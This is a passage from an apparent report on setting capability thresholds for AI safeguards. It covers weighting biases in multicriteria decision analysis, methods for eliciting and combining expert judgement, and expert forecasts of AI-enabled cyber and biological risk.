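Monat concludes that ordinary people cannot adjust weights properly, so analysts should stop relying on them to do so. Monat would instead set the ends of each scale at the best and worst levels the decision-maker can imagine, then have people rate importance in the usual way. Fixed scales are a good idea. If the cyber panel keeps its original scales after dropping C, the original weights remain correct and B still wins by 69.25 to 57.5. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* makes the more general point that rescaling scores without changing the weights can change a ranking.

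Monat's preference for importance ratings is less convincing. An importance rating fits a fixed scale only if the person giving it has the ends of that scale in mind, and nobody can tell whether they do. It seems safer to fix the scale and still ask how much the swing from one end to the other matters.

### Where the questions start

People who start from a number tend to stay too close to it, even when they know it is arbitrary. Psychologists call this anchoring, and most weighting methods provide an anchor. In swing weighting, people start by giving the most important criterion 100 points and work down, while in SMART (the simple multi-attribute rating technique) they start by giving the least important criterion 10 points and work up.

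Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, had university students use SMART and swing weighting to choose a mode of transport. Swing weighting gave more weight than SMART to the least important criteria and less to the most important ones. Rezaei and colleagues believe that both methods spread the weight too evenly. Their evidence includes an earlier experiment by Rezaei in which the right weights were known and both methods gave too much weight to the minor criteria.

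Anchoring also affects trade-off questions, although they involve no points. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people in six European countries about apartments that differed in rent, distance to work and distance to the shops. In one version, participants said how large an improvement in their most important criterion, usually rent, would be worth as much as the full improvement in each of the others. In the other, they said how large an improvement in each of the other criteria would be worth as much as the full improvement in the least important one.

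A consistent person would get the same weights both ways. But if people start from the worst level and don't adjust far enough, they name too small a cut in rent in the first version. This makes each euro of rent seem more valuable than it is, so the weight on rent is too high. In the second version, the same mistake makes the weight on the middle criterion too high.

The average results fit this account. The most important criterion received a weight of 0.59 in the first version and 0.55 in the second, while the middle one received 0.27 and 0.33. Some people's weights changed far more, in one case by 0.66 for the middle criterion. Sun and colleagues then used each person's two sets of weights to rank imaginary apartments, five at a time. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.69, so about 15% of pairs of apartments came out in opposite orders.

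A shift of 0.04 in the top weight would not change the result in the cyber example, where B keeps its lead until the weight on harm prevented reaches 0.64. In the AI research example, the panel gave warning time a weight of 0.5, and a shift down to 0.46 would make a factor of five the winner. The developer would then start its safeguards with no warning because of how the analyst had arranged the questions.

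The starting point also affects value functions. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei's *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (2025) reports an experiment with 320 people on the midpoint questions that the AI research panel used for warning time. The analyst's first suggestion for the midpoint changed the shape of the function and the total scores of the options. This could matter as much as a change in the weights, because the factor-of-two option went from first place to last when a straight line replaced the panel's curve. Using opposite starting points helped, and so did giving no starting point.

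### Do people make their weights too equal?

People might also give every criterion the same weight at first and then adjust too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) builds a model on this assumption to estimate and correct the bias. The assumption would also explain the splitting bias, since a criterion split into three starts with three equal shares instead of one.

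Marttunen and colleagues found no sign of such an equalising bias in practice. In 96 sets of weights from ten applications, the lowest weight on a main objective averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and only 5% of the sets were close to equal. But this test would detect the bias only in people whose weights end up equal or nearly equal. It would miss someone who should give a criterion a weight of 0.6 but gives it 0.43, because their weights are still far from equal.

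Averaging weights across a group doesn't solve the problem either. If one panel member gives safety a weight of 0.8 and access 0.2, and another does the reverse, both weights average 0.5, which neither member chose. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, show that averages over large groups move towards equal weights in this way and are a poor guide to individuals' weights. A developer that publishes only its panel's average weights could therefore make a sharply divided panel appear moderate.

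### Agreement between methods and over time

Experiments comparing weighting methods have produced different results on how much the choice of method matters. Fischer found that trade-off questions gave more weight to the most important criterion than swing weighting or direct rating did. Marttunen and colleagues cite a later comparison in which these three methods gave much the same weights. They also cite two experiments in which weights from the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) were more spread out than those from the other methods.

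AHP also limits how unequal the weights can be. On its standard scale of one to nine, no criterion can get more than 0.75 of the weight when there are four criteria, or more than 0.5 when there are ten. A panel that thinks missing a danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm would need weights of 0.99 and 0.01, but even with only two criteria the limit is 0.9. This is a good reason not to use the standard scale when one criterion is a catastrophe.

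The differences that Sun and colleagues found arose within a single questionnaire, which took less than 17 minutes on average. They don't show how much a person's weights would change over several months, when people might also change their minds for good reasons. An analysis could take that long, since Marttunen and colleagues report that a large environmental one with 10 to 15 participants can easily take six to 18 months.

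A panel can measure how stable its weights are by asking its members the same questions a few weeks later, without showing them their earlier answers. Members whose weights have moved should say whether anything has changed their minds. If they can't give a reason, the analysis should allow for about that much imprecision in the weights. A drift of 0.1 would be tolerable in the cyber example but not in the AI research one.

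### Weights in real decisions

Laboratory volunteers may not think carefully about imaginary apartments, so Marttunen and colleagues collected 230 sets of weights from 61 environmental and energy applications, mostly in water management and energy planning. Stakeholders gave the weights in 33 of the applications and experts in 17. The sample was not random and included many Swiss and Finnish cases that the researchers already knew.

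The number of criteria strongly affected the weights. With five criteria or fewer, the most important one received 0.4 on average, and with more than 15 it received only 0.18. In the longest lists, 71% of the criteria had weights of 0.05 or less. Weights fall partly because more criteria share the same total. But many minor criteria can together get too much weight. In three applications with 17 to 27 criteria, the five to eight least important ones together weighed as much as the most important. If an AI panel listed every inconvenience that safeguards cause, those inconveniences could together outweigh a serious harm without anyone having decided that they should.

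Participants also gave environmental objectives more weight than economic ones, with averages of 0.38 and 0.22, and 77% of the sets favoured the environment. This may be because few participants would have had to pay for the projects, because some people refuse on principle to trade nature for money, or because the options didn't differ much in cost. Published weights alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. A panel of AI safety researchers would probably favour safety for similar reasons, even if nobody distorted the weights on purpose, and a panel of product managers might favour early release.

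Some weights were clearly out of line with the ranges. In one wind-farm study, a participant weighted one point of public acceptance, on a scale from 1 to 10, seven times as heavily as a €117 million difference in investment costs. In another study, people rated importance directly and gave economic objectives little weight. The most expensive option ranked first, which two stakeholders had not expected.

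Marttunen and colleagues also describe a pollution-control experiment in which people put too much weight on emissions compared with the illness that emissions cause. Many of the measures available for AI are similarly indirect. A score on a hacking test only indicates possible harm, and a panel weighting the score directly must work out for itself how much harm each extra point represents. Experts should make that estimate first, so that the panel can weight the harm.

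### Which remedies work?

Stating the range in every question has the best support. Fischer's results suggest that people make almost none of the necessary adjustment to their weights without it, and well over half with it. Trade-off questions may do slightly better than swing weighting, but they are harder to answer. Sun and colleagues excluded 68 of the 404 people who completed the apartment questionnaire for giving values outside the stated limits or the same midpoint every time.

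Training is less reliable. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tried to reduce the splitting bias among local residents and students who were weighting criteria for the regulation of a lake and river system. According to Marttunen and colleagues, the bias appeared even when participants were told to avoid it, and some students treated the task as a calculation exercise to remove it. Weights produced this way are consistent but may not reflect the students' views about the lake.

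Eliciting weights by two methods helps only if the methods don't share a bias. If Rezaei and colleagues are right that SMART and swing weighting both favour minor criteria, the two could agree closely and both be wrong. The best-worst method is meant to avoid this by comparing every criterion with both the most and the least important one. In the transport experiment, it gave the important criteria more weight than either of the other methods did. That is an improvement only if the other methods' weights were too even, and Rezaei has a stake in that question because he invented the best-worst method.

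The experiment on apartments only weakly supports combining two directions. The combined weights fell between those from the two versions of the questions, but this was partly to be expected because Sun and colleagues had calculated them from the same answers. Asking in both directions is still useful, because the gap between the answers gives some idea of how firm the weights are.

Consistency checks take little effort and can catch large mistakes. One participant in the same experiment judged that shortening the commute from 15 km to 5 km was worth as much as cutting the rent from €1,500 to €1,000, and that having the shops 100 metres away instead of 500 was worth a cut to €1,200. Given this person's value function for rent, the two answers implied that the weight on distance to the shops should be 60% of the weight on commuting. But when the participant compared the shops with the commute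 directly, the answer implied 50%.

A similar question would reveal the splitting error in the cyber example. The full improvement in harm prevented is worth as much as the other three improvements together under the original weights, but 2.1 times as much after the split. The analyst could ask the panel whether it agrees with the higher figure. If it doesn't, the points for the three kinds of harm are too high.

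It is less clear whether a panel should weight a single flat list or work through branches. A flat list avoids the asymmetry bias, but it is prone to splitting bias and requires people to compare many criteria at once. Only one of the 61 applications was known to have used a flat list, so Marttunen and colleagues could not compare the two approaches. They recommend looking for ways to simplify any list of more than 15 criteria. A capability threshold should need far fewer. With four to six criteria, a flat list is manageable, and the panel can check for splitting bias by also weighting harm as a whole.

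Panels can also give ranges instead of exact weights. *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (Brunelli, Liang and Rezaei, 2026) proposes a method that infers weights from comparisons of whole options, accepts ranges as answers and prompts people to revise inconsistent answers. It was tried on one case, an evaluation of logistics performance. Ranges express a panel's uncertainty better than exact weights do, but they don't remove a bias that moves both ends in the same direction.

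A better range would cover the weights that different ways of asking produce. The cyber panel gave harm a weight of 0.5 when harm was a single criterion and a total of 0.68 when it was split into three. B wins in most of that range, but A wins above 0.64. The panel should therefore say that its choice depends on how it describes harm, and explain why it prefers one description.

### Would equal weights do just as well?

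If weights change so easily, a panel might reasonably weight all criteria equally. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued for this in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979). He found that formulas with equal weights often predicted outcomes such as students' grades about as well as formulas with fitted weights, and better than expert judges did. The experts' main contribution was to choose the right factors and to know whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

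Equal weights work well when the criteria tend to rise and fall together, because a model that scores high on one will probably score high on the others, so it hardly matters which counts for more. They work less well when the criteria conflict. Suppose a developer classifies models by whether a weighted sum of two scores is above average. The right weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the scores follow a normal distribution with equal spread. Equal weights then misclassify about 7% of models if the correlation between the scores is 0.5, 12% if the scores are uncorrelated, and 19% if the correlation is −0.5.

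An admissions office that makes hundreds of decisions can accept some mistakes if its decisions are good on average. A developer chooses a threshold once and applies it to a few models. The disputed ones are likely to be close to the cut-off, where a change in the weights matters most. Dawes could also check the predictions against what later happened to the students, but a threshold has no comparable outcome to show whether equal weights did well enough.

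Equal weights also don't avoid the splitting problem. In the cyber example, harm gets a quarter of the weight when it is one of four criteria and half when it is split into three of six, even though nobody has judged how important it is. B happens to win either way, with 70 points. In the AI research example, a factor of five gives no warning but would still win under equal weights, with 67 points against 47 for a factor of two.

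## How should the judgements of several experts be combined?

A panel that sets a threshold has to combine estimates of facts and judgements of value, and it should combine them separately. Averaging helps when experts estimate a fact, such as how many groups will attempt a biological attack next year, because some people's overestimates offset other people's underestimates. This reason for averaging does not apply when panel members judge how bad a delayed medicine is compared with a small chance of a mass killing, because that question has no true number as its answer.

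A vote on safeguards mixes experts' estimates of risk with their tolerance for it. Suppose a cautious expert thinks there is a 4% chance that a model is dangerous and would apply safeguards at anything above 1%. A more risk-tolerant colleague thinks the chance is 8% but would apply them only above 10%. The cautious expert votes for safeguards and the colleague votes against them, even though the colleague thinks the danger is twice as likely.

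Questions that look factual can also contain value judgements. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) asked 272 experts how likely various AI risks were to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion could count as catastrophic. If those outcomes are equally bad, each death is equivalent to a $100,000 loss. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) equates $100 billion with about 12,000 deaths, or over $8 million each. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels of harm may not be equivalent. Two experts who both answer "20%" may be thinking of very different catastrophes.

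### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, each expert answers privately and gives reasons. The organiser then circulates the answers and reasons without names, and the experts can revise their own answers. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much. Saeri and colleagues used three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or confident expert to sway the others, and seeing each other's reasons lets experts correct answers based on a misunderstanding.

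The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. In the first round, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, then states how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. An expert might be 70% sure that a model would raise an attacker's chance of success by between 5 and 20 percentage points. The analyst can stretch everyone's range to a common level of confidence, such as 90%, to make the ranges comparable. The group then meets to share evidence and clear up ambiguities, but doesn't try to agree. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the organiser averages the results.

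The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, seeks agreement among the experts. They read a shared summary of the evidence and practise on an unrelated question. Each expert then privately states a plausible range, a median and two quartiles, which together divide the range into four parts that seem equally likely to contain the truth. A facilitator turns each expert's numbers into a probability curve and displays the curves side by side, and the experts explain their differences. The group then chooses one curve to represent what a rational and impartial observer would believe after listening to the discussion. Judging from the observer's position lets experts contribute to a joint answer without giving up their own opinions. However, the result depends heavily on the facilitator, and a single curve can hide unresolved disagreement.

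### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's classical model, from the late 1980s, gives more weight to experts who have proved good at judging their own uncertainty. The experts first answer "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. Calleo (2026) describes the usual version in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. For each question, an expert estimates a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for the true value. These three numbers create four intervals, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

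The calibration score measures how well the expert's results match those percentages. It starts from

*T* = 2*N* × [*s*<sub>1</sub> ln(*s*<sub>1</sub>/*p*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *s*<sub>4</sub> ln(*s*<sub>4</sub>/*p*<sub>4</sub>)]

where *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the share of true answers that fell in each interval and *p* is the share that should have. A perfect match makes *T* zero. The score is the probability that an expert with perfect calibration would get a *T* at least this large by bad luck, which the analyst looks up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

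An expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so there is also an information score:

*I* = *p*<sub>1</sub> ln(*p*<sub>1</sub>/*r*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *p*<sub>4</sub> ln(*p*<sub>4</sub>/*r*<sub>4</sub>)

Here *r* is the fraction of the scale that each interval covers. The scale spans all the experts' answers and the true value, plus a margin of 10% at each end. The analyst averages *I* over the seed questions.

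An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. Suppose three experts, A, B and C, each answer 20 seed questions. For a well-calibrated expert, one, nine, nine and one of the true answers should fall in the four intervals, in that order. For simplicity, each expert always centres the middle 90% of their probability on the scale, and this range covers 40% of the scale for A, 20% for B and 10% for C.

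| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 63% |
| B | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 1.15 | 36% |
| C | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 1.76 | 1% |

Expert C gives the narrowest ranges, but eight of the 20 true answers fall outside them, so C has almost no influence. In practice the analyst also drops experts whose calibration is below a cut-off, usually chosen to give the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

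Suppose the panel estimates how many times AI multiplies a novice's chance of making a weapon, and the average estimates are 1.5 for expert A, 2 for B and 6 for C. The combined estimate is 3.2 with equal weights and 1.7 with performance weights. If safeguards start at a doubling, they would start under equal weights but not under performance weights.

### Do performance weights predict better?

Cooke and Louis Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights in 45 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this test favoured performance weights, because the researchers scored the forecasts with the same formula and questions that had produced the weights.

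Cross-validation is a fairer test because the analyst sets the weights using some of the seed questions and scores the combined forecast on the rest. Abigail Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 for 33 studies, using 80% of the questions to set the weights. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of them. Their forecasts were about twice as informative but less well calibrated, so the gain came from narrower ranges. That may be a good trade-off for routine forecasts, but it is less attractive for a catastrophic risk, because a range that is too narrow can leave out the outcome that matters most.

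The statistician Robert Clemen had earlier tested performance weights by leaving out one question at a time, and found no clear advantage for them. Cooke replied that this test was biased against them. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight, and the analyst then scores the combined forecast on that same question. Critics also object that experts could sometimes improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs. Cooke responds that experts score best by reporting honestly in the long run, when there are many seed questions, but most panels answer a few dozen at most.

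Calleo's objection is especially relevant to AI. The calibration score assumes that the seed questions are independent, but their answers often have a common cause. If a panel answers 20 questions about AI progress in one year and progress is unusually fast, even well-calibrated experts could give estimates that are too low on most of them. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

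The effect on the weights can be large. If the 20 questions in the example were worth only 12 independent ones, the simplest correction would multiply each *T* by 0.6. The weights would become 45%, 47% and 8%, and the combined estimate would rise from 1.7 to 2.1, which is above a doubling, even though the experts' answers were the same. Adding similar questions wouldn't help much, since Calleo shows that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number would be worth at most about 15 independent ones.

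Equal weights avoid this problem. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) also cites Bolger and Rowe's point that unequal weights are themselves uncertain. A developer could reasonably use equal weights for its main estimate and report a performance-weighted estimate alongside it. If the two estimates lead to different decisions, the developer should say so.

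### What AI panels have estimated

SaferAI, which also assessed the 12 developers' policies, has tried to turn AI test scores into estimates of risk. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a two-hour online workshop using the IDEA protocol. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of successfully creating and deploying malware without AI. The experts then estimated the chance if the group had a model that could solve a particular hacking challenge but nothing harder. They made estimates for five challenges, the easiest of which had taken the fastest human team seven minutes and the hardest five and a half hours.

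Eleven of the 20 invited experts accepted. Some dropped out and others misunderstood the question, which left five sets of estimates for the hardest challenges. The experts thought the models of the time raised the group's chance to between 30% and 35%, and a model able to solve the hardest challenges would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

The workshop had split the experts into two groups, which discussed the challenges separately. For the hardest challenge, three people in one group gave final estimates of the criminals' chance of success of 70%, 70% and 75%, while both people in the other group gave 38%. The group with the higher estimates thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them greatly. The other group thought that hacking challenges are tidy puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems. If a developer had consulted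 only one group, it would have concluded that AI either nearly tripled the criminals' chance of success or raised it by half, depending on the group.

In the next, larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 experts, of whom nine agreed to take part. The study estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each would make, the chance of success at each step and the damage for ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, and there were two rounds with a discussion in between.

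The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about probabilities, and they disagreed more when the assumed AI was more capable. A few very high estimates raised the average total loss in the combined results above the middle half of the estimates. Some experts were also poor at recognising when they might be wrong. An expert whose estimate is far from the panel's average should usually give a wider range, but the correlation between this distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's estimate was three times lower than the no-AI baseline for the same quantity.

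The researchers also had a language model play five imaginary experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and its figure for the total increase in risk was sometimes less than a tenth of the human one. The imaginary experts agreed with each other more than the real ones did, but their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because the same model produced all their answers. No data on real attacks could show which estimates were closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

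### Checking forecasts about biology

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* includes a forecast that can be checked against what happened. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

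The same experts thought safeguards would remove most of the extra risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies also kept their models closed and protected against jailbreaks, and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. These figures are useful for setting a threshold because they estimate how much safeguards would reduce the risk.

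A second check gave the opposite result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices before they were known. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Superforecasters came closest, with a median of 16%, and the 17 virologists were furthest off, with 40%. The groups were small and their differences were not statistically significant, so this is only modest evidence for preferring forecasters to virologists.

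As a group, these forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. A threshold based on their views could be wrong in either direction, depending on whether the developer applied it to test scores or to what people can do with a model. Averaging the forecasts would not have corrected either mistake, because most of the forecasters had erred in the same direction each time. Even giving all the weight to the superforecasters would have left the forecast for the laboratory trial three times too high.

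The trial also shows that AI panels could take seed questions from experiments whose results nobody knows yet, which developers often have under way. Parry and colleagues scored their participants on 12 questions with known outcomes and found that the most accurate fifth put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all participants. Choosing the best forecasters made less difference than one might expect, because people who agreed about the laboratory work could still disagree about how many terrorists there are.

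### What a wide spread means for a threshold

In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the participants put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a difference of at least 200 times. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in an earlier tournament, the median biorisk expert gave a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 0.01%. The choice of panel members can therefore affect the panel's estimate more than anything the members learn.

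When experts disagree widely, the method of averaging affects the answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey of 1,321 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Suppose five experts put the probability that a model is dangerous at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 40%. The median is 3% and the mean is 10.2%. A developer whose threshold for applying safeguards is 10% would apply them if it used the mean but not if it used the median.

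If each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct input for comparing expected losses, because it fully accounts for the chance that the most worried expert is right. The median is safer if that expert's 40% estimate might be a mistake. Both are defensible, so a developer should commit to one before seeing the estimates, to avoid picking whichever gives the answer it wants.

A confidence interval can make disagreement look smaller than it is. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21% on average, with a 95% interval from 15% to 27.5%. The interval measures how precisely the researchers estimated the average, so it would shrink if they recruited more experts who disagreed just as much. A published threshold should therefore come with the anonymous individual estimates.

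Righetti's report shows how hard it can be to tell whether a risk exceeds a threshold. Righetti estimated that AI able to coach people through laboratory work and attack planning would raise expected deaths from individual terrorists or very small groups from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The extra 12,000 deaths are valued at about $100 billion, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm as Righetti reads it. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates were 2,000 deaths a year without such AI and 8,000 with it, which would make the extra harm about half as large. Righetti's 90% range for deaths with such AI was 1,200 to 305,000 a year, or about $10 billion to $2.5 trillion at the same value per death.

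That range is far too wide to show whether the risk is above or below $100 billion. Waiting for it to narrow would also be a decision, and the developer can still apply the expected-loss rule. The spread is most useful for deciding what to investigate next. In the malware workshop, the experts disagreed mainly about whether hacking challenges resemble real attacks, which researchers can study directly.

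### Learning or conformity?

Discussion sometimes brings experts' estimates closer together for good reasons. One expert in the malware workshop first estimated that AI able to solve only the easiest challenge would give criminals a 75% chance of success, then lowered this to 30% after talking to the others. No one else had given an estimate above 35%, and some participants had misread the question, so the expert was probably correcting a mistake.

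The estimates for the second-hardest challenge are more worrying. The three people in the higher group went from 40%, 55% and 60% before discussion to 55%, 60% and 60% afterwards. The two in the lower group went from 32% and 35% to 33% each. Agreement increased within each group, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from about 18 percentage points to 25. Both groups had the same written material, so at least one must have become more confident without getting closer to the truth. Five people are too few to prove much, but the result shows why agreement within one panel is poor evidence that the panel is right.

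People may also accept a number simply because someone shows it to them. *Value of Agreement in Decision Analysis* (Pape, 2020) describes a workshop at Britain's National Audit Office where participants saw the median of their individual scores before the discussion and adopted it for 31 of 35 options. Pape also cites research in which people with views near the centre of a group had far more influence than those at the extremes, unless the outlier could demonstrate that they were right, which an expert on terrorism can't do if their evidence is secret.

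Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of their participants again three months later, after showing them the trial's results and each other's forecasts. The median risk of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of opinion narrowed considerably. The results gave participants a good reason to lower their estimates, but they had also seen everyone else's, so we can't tell how much of the change came from learning and how much from conformity. A developer could separate the two by giving half the panel only the new evidence and the other half both the evidence and their colleagues' forecasts. If only the second half converged, conformity would be the likely cause.

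Having experts make their second estimates privately, as IDEA does, is a sensible protection, and so is running two groups that don't meet until both have finished. SHELF asks experts to settle on a common probability curve, which needs more care because people who want to finish the meeting have a reason to agree.

### When the average represents nobody

Averaging cannot resolve a disagreement about values in the same way. In the cyber example, threshold A triggers safeguards early, B in the middle and C late. One panel member assigns a weight of 0.8 to harm prevented and prefers A. Another assigns it 0.05 and prefers C. Both divide the remaining weight among the other criteria in the original proportions. Their average weight for harm prevented is 0.425, and with that weight B ranks first, although it is neither member's first choice.

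B may still be a good compromise. When people use the same scores and differ only in their weights, averaging the weights gives each option the average of its totals, so an option that everyone dislikes can't win this way. But if a critic challenged the figure of 0.425, nobody on the panel would defend it.

Averaging also gives members a reason to exaggerate. Suppose three members assign weights of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.8 to harm prevented. The average is about 0.62, and B wins. If the third member claims a weight of 1 instead, the average rises to about 0.68 and A wins. The median is 0.55 in both cases, which is a reason to prefer it when members care strongly about the outcome.

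### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Economists have known since 1951 that combining preferences fairly is difficult. Suppose one expert ranks three thresholds A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking.

Kenneth Arrow proved that this is a general problem. When there are at least three options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The first is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too. The second is that the group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. The third is that no single person's preferences always determine the group's ranking.

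Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to methods that use only rankings. In MCDA, people also state how strongly they prefer one option to another, so a panel can add up these strengths instead of counting votes. But Amartya Sen later showed that this avoids the theorem only if strengths of preference can be compared between people. Using a scale from 0 to 100 doesn't guarantee that they can be. A patient who might die waiting for a medicine and an executive who finds the delay inconvenient could give delay the same share of their total weight. Making everyone's weights sum to 1 gives each person equal influence, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't measure how much each has at stake.

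Thresholds often have a natural order from early to late, which offers a simpler way to avoid the problem. If each member has a favourite and likes other thresholds less the further they are from it, majority preferences can't form a circle. The economist Duncan Black showed that the median member's favourite then beats or ties with every alternative. If five members want safeguards on AI research to start at factors of 1.5, 1.5, two, two and five, a factor of two wins. The circle above arose only because one member ranked the middle threshold last, which is unusual but not absurd. The approach is less useful when thresholds differ in several ways and have no single order.

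### One run for each viewpoint

A panel can avoid combining values at all by running the model separately for each viewpoint, with the same factual estimates every time. Here are the totals for the cyber example under three sets of weights:

| Viewpoint | Weight on harm prevented | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly concerned about attacks | 0.8 | **83.0** | 69.7 | 15.0 |
| The original panel | 0.5 | 57.5 | **69.3** | 37.5 |
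| Mainly concerned about lost access | 0.05 | 19.3 | 68.6 | **71.3** |

B comes first or second from every viewpoint and is never more than about 13 points behind the winner, while A is up to 52 points behind and C up to 68. The developer can therefore defend B to all three groups without inventing a set of weights that none of them holds. Comparing these gaps assumes that a point means roughly the same to each group, though B is never last even without that assumption. The developer would also have to justify its choice of groups.

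Separate runs also improve the case for a factor of two in the AI research example. It ranks first only within a narrow range of weights on warning time, which made it look fragile, but it scores less than three points below a factor of five at a weight of 0.45, and less than two points below a factor of 1.5 at a weight of 0.6. People whose weights differ by that much could all accept it. Someone who gave warning time a weight of only 0.2 would give a factor of five 80 points and a factor of two 42. No method of calculation would make a factor of two acceptable to that person, and a developer that chose it would have to say openly that it had decided against them.

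## Do decision conferences give stable results?

A decision conference is a facilitated meeting, often lasting two or three days, in which a group builds and tests a decision model. Practitioners report that participants usually leave with a shared plan. The best evidence on whether a second group would reach the same plan comes from panels that ranked drugs by the harm they do. These panels put the drugs in broadly similar orders but sometimes gave the same drug very different scores, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to set a threshold.

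### From invitation to report

Decision conferences began partly by accident. Phillips (2025) recalls in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* that Cameron Peterson, of the American consultancy Decisions and Designs, expected a small team of managers from Westinghouse's lift division at a workshop. About 20 came, so Peterson worked with all of them for three days and gave everyone a report at the end. Lawrence Phillips, of the London School of Economics, has run such meetings since the 1980s.

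Before a conference, the client sends each participant a "calling note" that explains the purpose, the likely stages and how to prepare. At the meeting, the leader accountable for the decision joins the discussion like everyone else. The facilitator keeps time, asks for evidence, sums up and brings the group back when it drifts towards an easier subject, but should not offer opinions on the decision. Participants watch the model on a screen and see the results change as they work.

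Phillips facilitated a two-day conference on drug harms at Ohio State University in July 2024. According to Broman (2026), the organisers sent 45 invitations and assembled 17 experts, three of whom had personal experience of drug use and recovery. The work went in this order:

1. **Criteria.** The panel took 16 criteria from an earlier British study and added withdrawal and legal consequences.
2. **Scores.** On each criterion, the most harmful of the 19 drugs got 100 and zero meant no harm. A drug with 50 was half as harmful as the worst one. Members argued over each score, and Phillips suggested taking the median once they were within five points of it.
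3. **Weights.** The panel used swing weighting, first within groups of related criteria and then across the groups.
4. **Tests.** The analysts changed the weights to see whether the ranking changed. The weight on deaths from a single use could rise from 8.1% to 15% before the order of the top four drugs changed.
5. **Checking.** Participants received the preliminary results after the meeting and asked for no changes.

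Scoring comes first because swing weights depend on what the two ends of each scale stand for.

Different people can score the options and set the weights. In 2005 and 2006, a British government committee had to recommend what to do with radioactive waste. Outside experts scored the options on 26 criteria, while local authorities, campaign groups and members of the public supplied the weights. The committee then combined the scores and weights at a three-day conference. Phillips reports that deep disposal came out ahead whichever group's weights the committee used. The same division of labour would suit AI thresholds.

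### When is a model good enough?

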